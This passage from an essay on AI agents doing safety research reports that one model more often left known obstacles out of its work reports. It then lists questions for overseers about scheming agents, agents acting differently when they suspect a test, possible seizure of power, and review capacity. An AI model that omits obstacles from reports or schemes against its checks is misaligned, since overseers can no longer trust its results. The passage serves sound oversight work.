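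GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An omission that might waste a few hours in ordinary office work could, in safety research, hide the reason to doubt a result.

### What to ask before handing over research

Anyone who has to approve a handover, whether a company's head of safety or a regulator, should put these questions to the developer.

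1. How does the developer know that the present agent is not scheming? The answer should not depend on research by that agent that nobody could check.
2. Which conclusions depend on fuzzy judgements, and who made them? Outside experts should make the same judgements separately. If they disagree widely, the developer has no basis for a precise estimate of the risk.
3. What single mistake would make most of the evidence worthless? The developer should estimate how likely that mistake is. If there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw that would hide any unsafe system, the developer can't claim that its tests miss only 0.03 percent of them.
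4. How does the agent behave when it has no reason to suspect a test? Records of real work are useful here, although an agent may never have had a chance to seize power during that work.
5. How many planted errors did the reviewers find? If they found 70 out of 100, they probably miss at least 30 percent of the real ones.
6. Which tests has the developer never used in training? The agent's results on those deserve the most weight.
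7. How much of the work will people still check? If agents write 500 papers a week and the reviewers can study 20, the reviewers need a good reason to trust the other 480.
8. What result would make the developer refuse, and who could enforce the refusal? The developer should answer before it sees the results. It should also say which tasks the agent would keep if the answer were no, such as finding software flaws that people can confirm for themselves.
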